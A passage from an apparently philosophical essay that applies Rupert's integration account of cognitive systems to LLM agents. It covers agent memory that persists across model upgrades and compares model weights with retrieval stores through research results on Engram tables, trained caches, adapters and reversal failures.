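This calculation covers only pairs of mechanisms, to keep it short. Four mechanisms make six pairs, and each pair has two conditional probabilities, so there are twelve for each task type. Because the mechanisms contribute independently, the probability that one contributes is the same whichever other mechanism is given.

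| Probability that this contributes, given any one of the others | Product questions | Each other task type |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 1 |
| M | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| S | 0.9 | 0.02 |

The natural gap lies between 0.02 and 0.8, so a cut-off of 0.7 is reasonable. All twelve probabilities for product questions are above it, and each mechanism appears in six of them. For each other type of question, the three probabilities that S contributes fall below the cut-off, which leaves nine. W, R and M each appear in five of those nine. S still appears in three, because W, R and M are likely to be contributing on the rare occasions when S does.

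This is the problem of the guest at the concert. If researchers discount the probabilities that rest on these rare uses of S, six probabilities remain for each of the other types. W, R and M each appear in four of these six, and S appears in none.

| Mechanism | Appearances, all probabilities | Appearances, rare uses of S discounted |
|---|---|---|
| W | 6 + 4 × 5 = 26 | 6 + 4 × 4 = 22 |
| R | 6 + 4 × 5 = 26 | 6 + 4 × 4 = 22 |
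| M | 6 + 4 × 5 = 26 | 6 + 4 × 4 = 22 |
| S | 6 + 4 × 3 = 18 | 6 + 4 × 0 = 6 |

The full procedure, with all fifty probabilities for each task type, gives the same ranking. W, R and M each appear 134 times and S appears 114 times. After the discount, these scores fall to 78 and 38. The discount matters more here because the scores are fairly close without it.

Rupert's account would probably include the notes in the agent's cognitive system but not the manuals, because the agent uses the notes for more kinds of work. Both are text stored outside the weights, so location doesn't distinguish them. Manuals that the agent needed for every kind of work would score as well as the notes.

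The result for the notes depends on the cut-off. At 0.85, which is above the notes' probability of contributing, M would appear 11 times and S 13, compared with 21 for W and R. Rupert allows that there might be more than one gap. Systems could then be nested, with the most tightly integrated mechanisms at the centre. He thinks the most interesting form of the extended view concerns that central group.

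A system can use its store constantly but for only one kind of task. In Khan and Lipizzi's main experiment, code checked the store before every investigation, but the agent handled only security alerts. Digital Andy is similarly narrow. Its search runs for every question, and if the retrieved passages always affected the answer, every probability would be 1, leaving no gap to separate the store from the weights. Rupert says that "all bets are off" for a subject without a reasonably wide range of behaviour, so his account doesn't apply to a system that does one thing and doesn't support excluding its store.

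### What counts as one mechanism

The example treats the whole language network as one mechanism, which could hardly fail the test. If the list of mechanisms included the network's parts, some of them might score no better than the manuals. Some language models contain many subnetworks called experts and use only a few of them to process each piece of text. Suppose one expert contributed to 90% of product questions and 2% of other episodes. It would have the same record as S, and therefore the same score, although it is inside the weights. Clark's worry about modules applies here too, since a critic who excludes the manuals because of their narrow use would also have to exclude the expert.

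Combining mechanisms can have the opposite effect. Suppose someone treats the manuals and the notes as a single mechanism, "external memory", which contributes whenever either does. The probability that at least one contributes is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98 for product questions and 1 − 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.804 for the others. Both are above 0.7, so external memory now scores as well as W and R, and the manuals enter the system along with the notes.

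How researchers divide the tasks affects the scores in the same way. If they split product questions into five types, such as installation and repairs, and the percentages stay the same for each type, the discounted count becomes 46 for W, R and M and 30 for S. The manuals' score rises from about a quarter of the highest score to about two thirds, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

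Rupert expects science to settle how to tell one mechanism from another. Researchers begin with intuitive categories of behaviour, such as language tasks and memory tasks, and revise them if they lead to confused results. Neuroscientists can also look for natural divisions among the brain's mechanisms. A retrieval system's division into separate files and programs, however, may reflect how people prefer to build software. Someone who wants to use Rupert's account to exclude a store therefore needs another reason for treating the store and the network as separate mechanisms.

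It is also unclear which part of a retrieval store would count as the mechanism. The search software easily qualifies because it stays in place and handles one question after another. A retrieved passage is more like a passing input, as light is to vision, because a copy of it enters the context window, affects one answer and is gone when the task ends. The search might therefore belong to the agent's cognitive system while the text it retrieves does not.

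The comparison with light works well for a weather report that the agent reads once on the web. It works less well for a paragraph in a manual, because the same stored paragraph lasts and, unlike a photon, can contribute to thousands of answers. To exclude the paragraph, Rupert would have to say that text is not a mechanism because it does nothing until something reads it. This would also exclude the agent's notes and Otto's notebook, however broadly they are used. The system might then include the ability to consult notes but none of the facts in them, whereas Clark and Chalmers wanted to show that Otto's belief was in the notebook.

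### When the model changes and the notes stay

A person's brain usually outlasts any particular notebook, but an agent's memory store often outlasts its model. Goyal and Ray (2026) point out in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* that a store may accumulate memories for months or years, while developers replace the models around it much sooner. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes an agent called Ada that runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, which keeps nothing between sessions. Software maintains Ada's identity by adding text to the context window, including memories of earlier sessions and a statement of eleven values. Because this text is stored outside the weights, the design does not tie Ada to a particular model.

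*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines a lasting agent as its identity, memory and code, so that the agent can survive a change of model, software or server. The paper uses "identity" only in a functional sense and makes no claim about personhood. If this definition is right, a model is more like something the agent uses temporarily than the owner of the stored notes.

Experiments can measure how much carries over between models. Goyal and Ray wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions about each, using random codes as answers so that no model could know them from training. Two small models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, each turned the histories into memory. Goyal and Ray then compared how well a model answered from its own store with how well it answered from the other model's.

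When the models recorded facts in a fixed format, changing which model wrote the notes made almost no difference. When they wrote summaries in ordinary language, inheriting the other model's notes raised accuracy by 9.91 percentage points in one direction and lowered it by 13.28 in the other. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers and Llama's kept only 64.5%, which probably explains much of the difference. A new model can thus gain or lose accuracy depending on how well its predecessor took notes. However, the average loss across both directions did not exceed the five-point threshold that the researchers had set in advance.

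Rewriting poor notes using only the notes themselves did not bring a model to 90% of what it achieved with its own store in any of the 48 histories. With access to the original record, rewriting reached that level in 34 of the 48 histories for one direction of change. Information the old model had left out could be recovered only if someone had kept the original record.

An agent's records can also pass on ways of working. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, had one model complete the first part of a series of related tasks, such as a set of purchases, and another model finish it with the first one's full history in its context. They measured habits such as the length of search queries and how often a model mentioned checking its work. If X is the old model and Y the new one, the shift in a habit is

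π = (v_XY − v_Y) / (v_X − v_Y),

where v_X and v_Y are the averages for each model working from its own history, and v_XY is the average for Y working from X's. A value of 0 means that the new model kept its own habit, and 1 means that it matched its predecessor.

The new models often behaved more like their predecessors. In the shopping tasks, a larger model that inherited a smaller one's history mentioned checking and budgets almost as rarely as the smaller one did. When the smaller model inherited the larger one's history, its success rate rose by about 35 points, which closed most of the gap of nearly 50 points between the two models working alone. When Choi and colleagues passed on summaries instead of full histories, the new models kept more of their own habits. Short notes, which are closer to what many agents store, may therefore carry less of an agent's character than a complete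 record does.

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related experiment in which two agents in a simulated society swapped memories and conversation histories but kept their own persona prompts. For comparison, the researchers also ran unchanged copies of both agents from the same starting point. In all 88 passages of reasoning compared, the wording of an agent with swapped memories was closer to that of the other agent's unchanged copy than to that of its own. This shows that memories can matter more than a persona prompt, but the experiment did not compare their influence with that of the weights.

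These findings suggest that the records matter to what persists, but also that the agent is more than its records. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) notes that a new model may use the same memories differently. For this reason, *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) argues that successfully moving an agent's files doesn't show that its identity has survived, and that researchers must test what the agent does afterwards.

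Rupert's account can describe such a change. Suppose the agent in the invented example has completed 900 episodes of each type with its old network and 100 with a new one. Based on history alone, the old network has a 0.9 probability of contributing when the notes do, and the new one has a 0.1 probability. The account would then include the network that the developer has removed and exclude the one now in use. Rupert's revision corrects this by considering what each network would contribute from now on, so it includes the new network and excludes the old one. The notes' probability stays at 0.8, so both versions include them in the system.

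The conclusion that an agent's notes belong to the cognitive system assumes that the subject is the agent. Suppose instead that the subject is the trained network, and that a thousand equally busy agents run on it, each with its own notes. Any one agent's notes then contribute to only 0.08% of the network's episodes, and the discount for rare events puts them outside the system.

The account cannot settle which subject is the right one, because it starts by assuming one. This causes little trouble with people, since Rupert uses "subject" as psychologists do when they say they recruited eighteen subjects, and people in a laboratory are easy to count. An agent has no such obvious unit. Developers can copy its notes into two running programs, and *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* raises the question of whether both would then be the original. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats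 whether to study the model, the system or the environment as a recurring question, since a capacity missing from a bare model may appear when software is built around it.

A person's brain both lasts and supplies the flexibility that Rupert considers essential to intelligence, so he can look for both in one system. In an agent that changes models, the two are separate. Its notes last but do nothing by themselves, much like Metamorpho's trunk, while the network that makes it flexible is temporary. If the agent is the persisting system, its notes can be part of its cognition and its network is a replaceable part. If the trained network is the persisting system, the notes are outside material, and the system ends when the developer retires the network.

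## Whether weights differ from stores in kind or in degree

Calling a trained network the lasting system and its notes outside material assumes that the weights are the network's own memory. Obvious practical differences might justify this assumption. A store is usually kept apart from the weights, holds readable text that someone wrote, has no effect until a search finds something in it, and is easy to edit. Its entries are also separate from one another, whereas a network learns everything together.

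One of these differences is a difference in kind only if it rests on a feature that every model's weights have and no retrieval store has, or the reverse. That feature must also matter to whether something is part of a mind. Engineers have built many systems that combine features of weights and stores, and these make good test cases.

### Location

Weights are inside the model and a store is outside it, but being inside is not simply a matter of location. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a DeepSeek design that builds a large lookup table into a language model. At certain layers, a fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into row numbers, and the network fetches those rows and adds their contents to its calculation. Training sets the numbers in the table, just as it sets the other weights.

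Because the row numbers depend only on the text so far, software can work out early which rows the network will need. Cheng and colleagues put a table of 100 billion numbers in a computer's ordinary memory, away from the graphics processor that ran the network, and this slowed text generation by at most 2.8%. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes moving such tables to a separate pool of memory. Such tables are no longer only experimental. The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has 196 billion numbers in its Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes similar tables from a second developer.

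A critic could distinguish Engram from a retrieval store by how information reaches the calculation, since Engram's rows enter the network's middle layers, whereas a retrieved passage arrives as text in the context window. But some stores also feed the middle layers. In *Extended Mind Transformers*, Klett and Ahle (2024) ran documents through an ordinary trained model and saved the keys and values that its attention mechanism computed. When the model later answered a question, its layers searched these with their own queries and attended to the closest matches along with the text in the context window. The weights did not change, and anyone could swap the saved documents for others. The method worked well only when most of the layers had access to the saved material, a result they connect with Clark and Chalmers' requirement that outside information be constantly and immediately available.

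On this reading of "inside", an engineer could make a store part of the model's memory just by connecting it differently. Defenders of the extended view would welcome that result, but a critic who wants to exclude stores as such can't rely on location.

### Readable text and distributed numbers

Anyone can open Digital Andy's store and read the sentence about Clark's cat, whereas a fact in a network may depend on many numbers that a reader can't interpret. Yet Cheng and colleagues recount that many researchers interpret a language model's feed-forward layers as key-value memories, an idea Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021. The first part of such a layer detects a pattern in its input, and the second part adds information associated with that pattern. Later researchers traced some facts to particular layers and even to individual neurons. If they are right, weights have some of the item-by-item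 structure of a store, though a pattern detector is still very different from a sentence.

Stores can also consist of unreadable numbers, as Klett and Ahle's does. Text has the clear advantage that any model can use it. Smart and colleagues report that Digital Andy's store works just as well with newer models, without any changes to the text. Information encoded in weights belongs to one model, and *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) points out that developers must encode it again from the original records for each new one. But models generally can't use keys and values saved from another model either. The sharp distinction is therefore between text and numbers, and some stores, like weights, consist of numbers.

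Being readable also does not seem to stop something from being a memory. If neuroscientists learned to read Inga's memories from a brain scan, the memories would still be hers.

### Training and writing

Training sets a network's weights, while people or software write the contents of a store. Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Document Live*, tested a method called Cartridges that does not fit this distinction. Like Klett and Ahle's method, Cartridges gives the model a cache of keys and values in place of a document, but in Cartridges training sets the numbers in the cache.

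First, a language model writes questions about the document. The model that will use the cache then answers them with the document in its context window. Write x for a question, d for the document, c for the cache and y for an answer. Training adjusts c, and nothing else, to reduce the difference between two probability distributions,

D( p(y | x, d) ‖ p(y | x, c) ),

until the model answers with the cache much as it did with the document. The result is a product of training, like the weights, but software can load and remove it like a file.

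People can also write to weights. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* describes editing methods that insert individual facts into a network, in some cases thousands of them. It also describes networks that convert a document into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers add to a network without changing the original ones. The conversion takes a single step, and no one trains the adapter on the document.

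Training and writing are different processes, but the difference doesn't separate weights from stores, because a store such as a cache can also be trained. If a history of training can give a network's states underived content, the case for a trained cache having such content is much the same.

### The need for a search

The sentence about Lolo had no effect on Digital Andy's answer until the search found it. A conventional network needs no such search, because every weight takes part in processing every token. Other networks select which weights to use. Cheng and colleagues mention designs with trained memory layers, which contain many key-value pairs and use only a few at a time. Engram selects rows by a formula that training does not influence.

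Nor does the network automatically accept what Engram's lookup returns. It computes a gate,

α = σ(h · k / √d),

where h represents the network's current state, k is a key computed from the fetched rows, d is the length of these lists and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the fetched content by α before using it. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) explains that the gate suppresses this content when it disagrees with the context. Some of a model's own trained numbers thus lack the automatic endorsement that Otto gives his notebook.

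There are also stores that take part in every step. In a nearest-neighbour language model, the software searches a record of the training text for passages like the current one and notes which words came next. It then mixes the two sources of prediction:

p(y | x) = λ · p_store(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_model(y | x),

where x is the text so far, y is a possible next token and λ is the weight given to the store. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, criticise such systems for searching constantly whether or not it helps.

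A system may even have to find the right weights before it can use them. In *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate adapter on the facts about each of 150 films. In a test on 30 of the films, the model answered 30% of new questions correctly with the right film's adapter, but only 1.7% with another film's adapter or none. When the researchers withheld the right adapter and used embeddings to pick a substitute, the model did no better than with no adapter. Adapters for similar films, even films by the same director, did not contain the answers.

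Even without adapters, a network may fail to recall a fact because the question has the wrong form. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on the capitals of invented countries. They first trained one copy only on statements, such as "The capital of A is B", and the other on the same statements plus four other forms of each fact, including a question and a dialogue. They then trained both copies identically on new capitals, given only as statements.

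Both copies could then complete statements about the new capitals more than 99% of the time. The researchers also tested them on a list format that neither had seen, "- Capital of X:". The copy that had seen only statements never answered correctly, while the other was right 97.7% of the time. Four times as much training on the new facts did not help the first copy. But when the researchers replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state that a statement produced, it answered correctly 96.3% of the time, so the fact had been in its weights throughout. Digital Andy failed in a similar way when its store contained the sentence about Lolo but the search returned the wrong sections.

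Recall from weights and retrieval from a store both depend on a suitable cue. Searching a text store is usually a separate step whose results an engineer can list, unlike recall from conventional weights. Trained memory layers and film adapters show that this is a difference between common designs, not between weights and stores as such.

### Editing and removal

Because stores are much easier to edit than weights, Zhao and colleagues built Large Memory Language Models, which learn to look facts up in a database instead of memorising them.

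The researchers used a language model to mark facts in a large collection of Wikipedia text. For the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15th, 1769", it would insert a request for Napoleon's date of birth just before the date. The facts went into a database of 54.6 million entries. Language models normally learn by reducing their error on every token, but here the training ignored the tokens that the database had supplied. If V is the set of positions those tokens occupy, the quantity that training reduces is

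L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over positions t not in V.

The model therefore learns to write the request, and training does little to teach it the date. The table compares one such model, with 382 million weights, to a standard model of the same size trained on the same text.

| Model | Supported statements in biographies it wrote | Factual sentences completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
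| Standard | 14.0% | 52.0% |
| With database | 31.9% | 58.1% |
| Same model, database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% |

In a separate test on invented authors, Zhao and colleagues made a model forget some of them by deleting their entries from the database, and its other abilities did not suffer. Methods that remove facts by further training often damage related knowledge. But the model still completed over a third of the factual sentences without the database (last row of the table), so its weights held a good deal of factual knowledge. Deleting an entry therefore removes a fact from the system only if the weights do not also store it.

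How easily someone can remove a fact depends on how many places hold it and on what else its removal would change. Both vary by degree among weights and among stores. Some weights are as easy to remove as a database entry. Pulici and colleagues' model, for example, can answer almost nothing about a film without that film's adapter. Text in a store can also be hard to remove. Clark has written about Otto many times, so an engineer who wanted to remove everything about Otto from Digital Andy's store would have to find every mention.

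Weights, like human memory, are hard to edit. That doesn't by itself make them part of a mind, since an inscription carved in granite is also hard to edit.

### What follows from a stored fact

If Inga learns that the museum has moved to 51st Street, she will take a different route and realise that her old guidebook is wrong, without having to revise each belief separately. If someone changes the address in Otto's notebook, the directions he wrote on another page stay the same. A critic could therefore say that facts in weights combine with everything else the model has learned, while entries in a store remain isolated. This sense of "integrated" differs from Rupert's, which concerns how many kinds of task a mechanism contributes to. It is also the most promising basis for a difference in kind, because combining with other beliefs is arguably part of what beliefs do.

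Researchers can test the claim by giving a model the same facts through training and, separately, in its context window, then asking questions whose answers follow from them. The best-known failure is what Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that requires "B is A".

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the test with Berglund and colleagues' one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some of the celebrities, the training text always gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". The researchers then gave the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the description and compared the probabilities it assigned to the right name and three wrong ones. Guessing would have been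 right a quarter of the time. With all the descriptions in its context window, the model was almost always right. After training on them, it was almost always wrong, because it assigned higher probabilities to names that had followed a description in training.

They also tested simple logical inferences with invented words. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" together imply that all troff are yomp. The trained model did better than chance, and the model with the statements in context did much better.

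A model can fail to recall the reverse of a statement from its weights even when it has learned how to reverse statements. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Latent learning* with small models trained from scratch. They taught one model 20,000 relations between invented entities, along with the reverse of 19,800 of them, and tested it on the remaining 200 reversals. The model could reverse a relation that was in its context, and it could recall the 200 original relations, but it got almost none of their reversals right from its weights.

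In another of their experiments, a model learned many codes, each matching 40 symbols with their coded forms. For some codes, certain symbols appeared in the list that defined the code but never in a coded message. The trained model could recite the whole list, and it could encode those symbols correctly when the list was in its context, but it almost always failed when the list wasn't there. A model that writes out its reasoning might get around this by reciting the list before applying it, but it would then be working from its context window.

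Editing a fact in the weights has the same weakness. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* reports that such edits do not spread to logically related facts, a problem researchers discuss as "ripple effects". For instance, a network edited to name a new director for a film might still give the old director's birthplace when asked where the film's director was born. The same thing happens with the directions in Otto's notebook. Training a network on new text does not reliably solve the problem either. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) found that it gave only marginal improvements on questions that require combining several facts.

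### Where weights do better

The advantage of context has limits. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested a model on 19 questions that each required combining two facts about drugs. The model answered 6 correctly with all 500 facts in its context window, and 15 when software retrieved only the relevant ones. Nineteen questions are too few for a precise estimate, but Lampinen and colleagues also noticed interference as the context grew. For their largest sets of documents, they put only an eighth of each set in the context window.

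Weights are better than stores at drawing on what many examples have in common. When a made-up world had enough regularity, as the real world does when most things with feathers also have wings, models could often work out facts missing from their training. Even reversals succeeded more often than chance in this setting. A store cannot do this by itself, because a passage the search doesn't return has no influence on the answer.

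The ability to use retrieved text also comes from the weights. The small models in *Latent learning* did well on the reversals and codes when the experimenters supplied relevant training documents, but only if their training had included examples in which one part of a text helped with another. Without those examples, accuracy on the hard tests was only about 12% for reversals and 6% for codes, even with the right documents in context.

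Cheng and colleagues found similar evidence when they switched off the lookup tables in a trained Engram model. The model kept only 29% to 44% of its scores on tests of factual knowledge, but 81% to 93% on tests of reading comprehension. The rest of the network could still work with the text it was given, although it had lost much of its access to facts.

The assumption that the weights are the integrated store holds for the patterns and skills that run through a great deal of text. There is much weaker evidence that the weights integrate each particular fact with the others, and a newly trained fact can be less available for reasoning than the same fact on a retrieved page. Zhou and colleagues offer a way to understand this by comparing external memory to a shopping list, which replaces the hard task of recalling items with the easier one of recognising them.

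These experiments mostly used small or older models and tested facts that the models had seen in few forms. A model usually learns important real-world facts from many texts that state them in different ways, which makes them easier to recall and use. Lampinen and colleagues reproduced some of this benefit by having a model infer consequences of the training statements while it had those statements in context, then adding the consequences to the training text. A model trained on the expanded text often did as well as one given the facts in context, and sometimes better. How well a fact in the weights combines with others therefore depends on how the network learned it.

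A critic can fairly object that these experiments compare weights with the context window, not with a store. A passage gains the advantages of context only after the search has fetched it. Until then the model can't combine it with anything, while the weights are always in use. This is the best argument for a difference in kind, and it holds for Digital Andy but not for every system. A row in an Engram table has no effect until the right tokens retrieve it, and a film's adapter has no effect until something loads it. Both consist of trained numbers, so if having no effect before retrieval excludes a passage from memory, it excludes some trained numbers too.

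Facts in weights also affect one another in ways unrelated to reasoning. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that training all of a model's weights on new documents made it worse at unrelated tasks. Loading a trained cache had a similar effect, lowering scores on general tests by 6% and on a coding test by 13% without changing the weights. The effect therefore doesn't seem to be a mark of a single, interconnected memory.

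| Proposed difference | Design that goes against it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Weights are inside the model | Engram tables in ordinary memory; saved documents that the layers search | How the information enters the calculation, which engineers can change |
| Weights are unreadable numbers | Stores of keys and values | A line between text and numbers |
| Training produces weights | Trained caches; facts written into weights | Two processes, each of which can produce either |
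| Weights need no search | Trained memory layers; one adapter per film | A separate search step in most text stores |
| Weights are hard to edit | Removable adapters | A large difference of degree |
| Facts in weights combine with others | Reversal failures; edits that do not spread | Better use of broad patterns, and influence without retrieval in conventional networks |

### Intermediate cases and gaps

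One mixed design is enough to refute the claim that *every* set of weights differs from *every* store in a given respect, but mixed designs do not show that typical weights and stores are alike. Similarly, viruses have some of the features of living things, but a horse still differs in important ways from a stone.

A boundary can also rest on a difference of degree. Greenland and Australia are both land surrounded by water, and geographers call one an island and the other a continent largely because of their size. Australia is about three and a half times as large as Greenland, and no landmass is between them in size. If landmasses came in every size between the two, any dividing line would be arbitrary, although the largest and smallest would still differ greatly. Rupert's search for a natural gap relies on the same idea. A critic could therefore accept that all six differences are matters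 of degree and still draw a boundary, if real systems cluster on either side of a gap.

Zhao and colleagues arrange language models along a spectrum, from those that keep everything in their weights to those that keep as much as possible in a store. The spectrum shows which designs are possible but doesn't show how many systems fall at each point.

Rakotonirina and colleagues gave a model the same documents in six ways and averaged its scores on five sets of questions. One method, Compaction, shrinks the keys and values for a document in a way meant to preserve the attention the model would give the full text.

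| How the model received the document | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text in the context window | 73.6 |
| Compaction | 73.4 |
| Trained cache (Cartridges) | 70.6 |
| Adapter that adjusts existing layers | 64.5 |
| Adapter that adds small new layers | 62.2 |
| Training of all the weights | 59.8 |
| No document | 24.9 |

The methods that change or add weights scored between 59.8 and 64.5, and the other three between 70.6 and 73.6. The 6.1-point gap between the groups is more than twice any gap between adjacent scores within a group. By these scores, trained caches belong with text in context, even though training produced them.

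However, a system's place relative to the gap depends on its settings and the task. In that comparison, the two kinds of cache were half the size of the full set of keys and values. When the researchers shrank them further, Compaction's score on questions about company finances fell from 66.4 to 19.3, and the methods that use weights overtook it. When the model had to work with several retrieved documents at once, trained caches scored 29 points above the methods that use weights and 15 above Compaction, so Compaction was about midway between them. These scores measure only how well a system answers questions.

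With Engram's tables switched off, the model kept at most 44% of its performance on any factual test and at least 81% on any reading test. These results also seem to show a gap, but Cheng and colleagues concentrated on these two kinds of test because they were the extremes, so results for other tasks might well fall between them.

The systems people use every day probably cluster. In an ordinary language model with a text store, the weights are at one end of nearly every row in the first table of differences and the store is at the other. But none of these studies measures a broad sample of systems on all six features, and mixed designs are becoming more common. For example, Engram tables make up about a quarter of the numbers in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

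A boundary that rests on clusters would also depend, oddly, on which other systems exist. If engineers built enough mixed systems to fill the gap, the case for excluding Digital Andy's store from its memory would disappear, even though Digital Andy had not changed. Rupert avoids this problem by looking for a gap among the mechanisms of a single system. An engineer could look for a similar gap by switching off parts of a system one at a time and measuring the effect on many kinds of task. Cheng and colleagues' test was a small step in this direction, but it suggests a line between the lookup tables and the rest of the network, both of which consist of trained weights.
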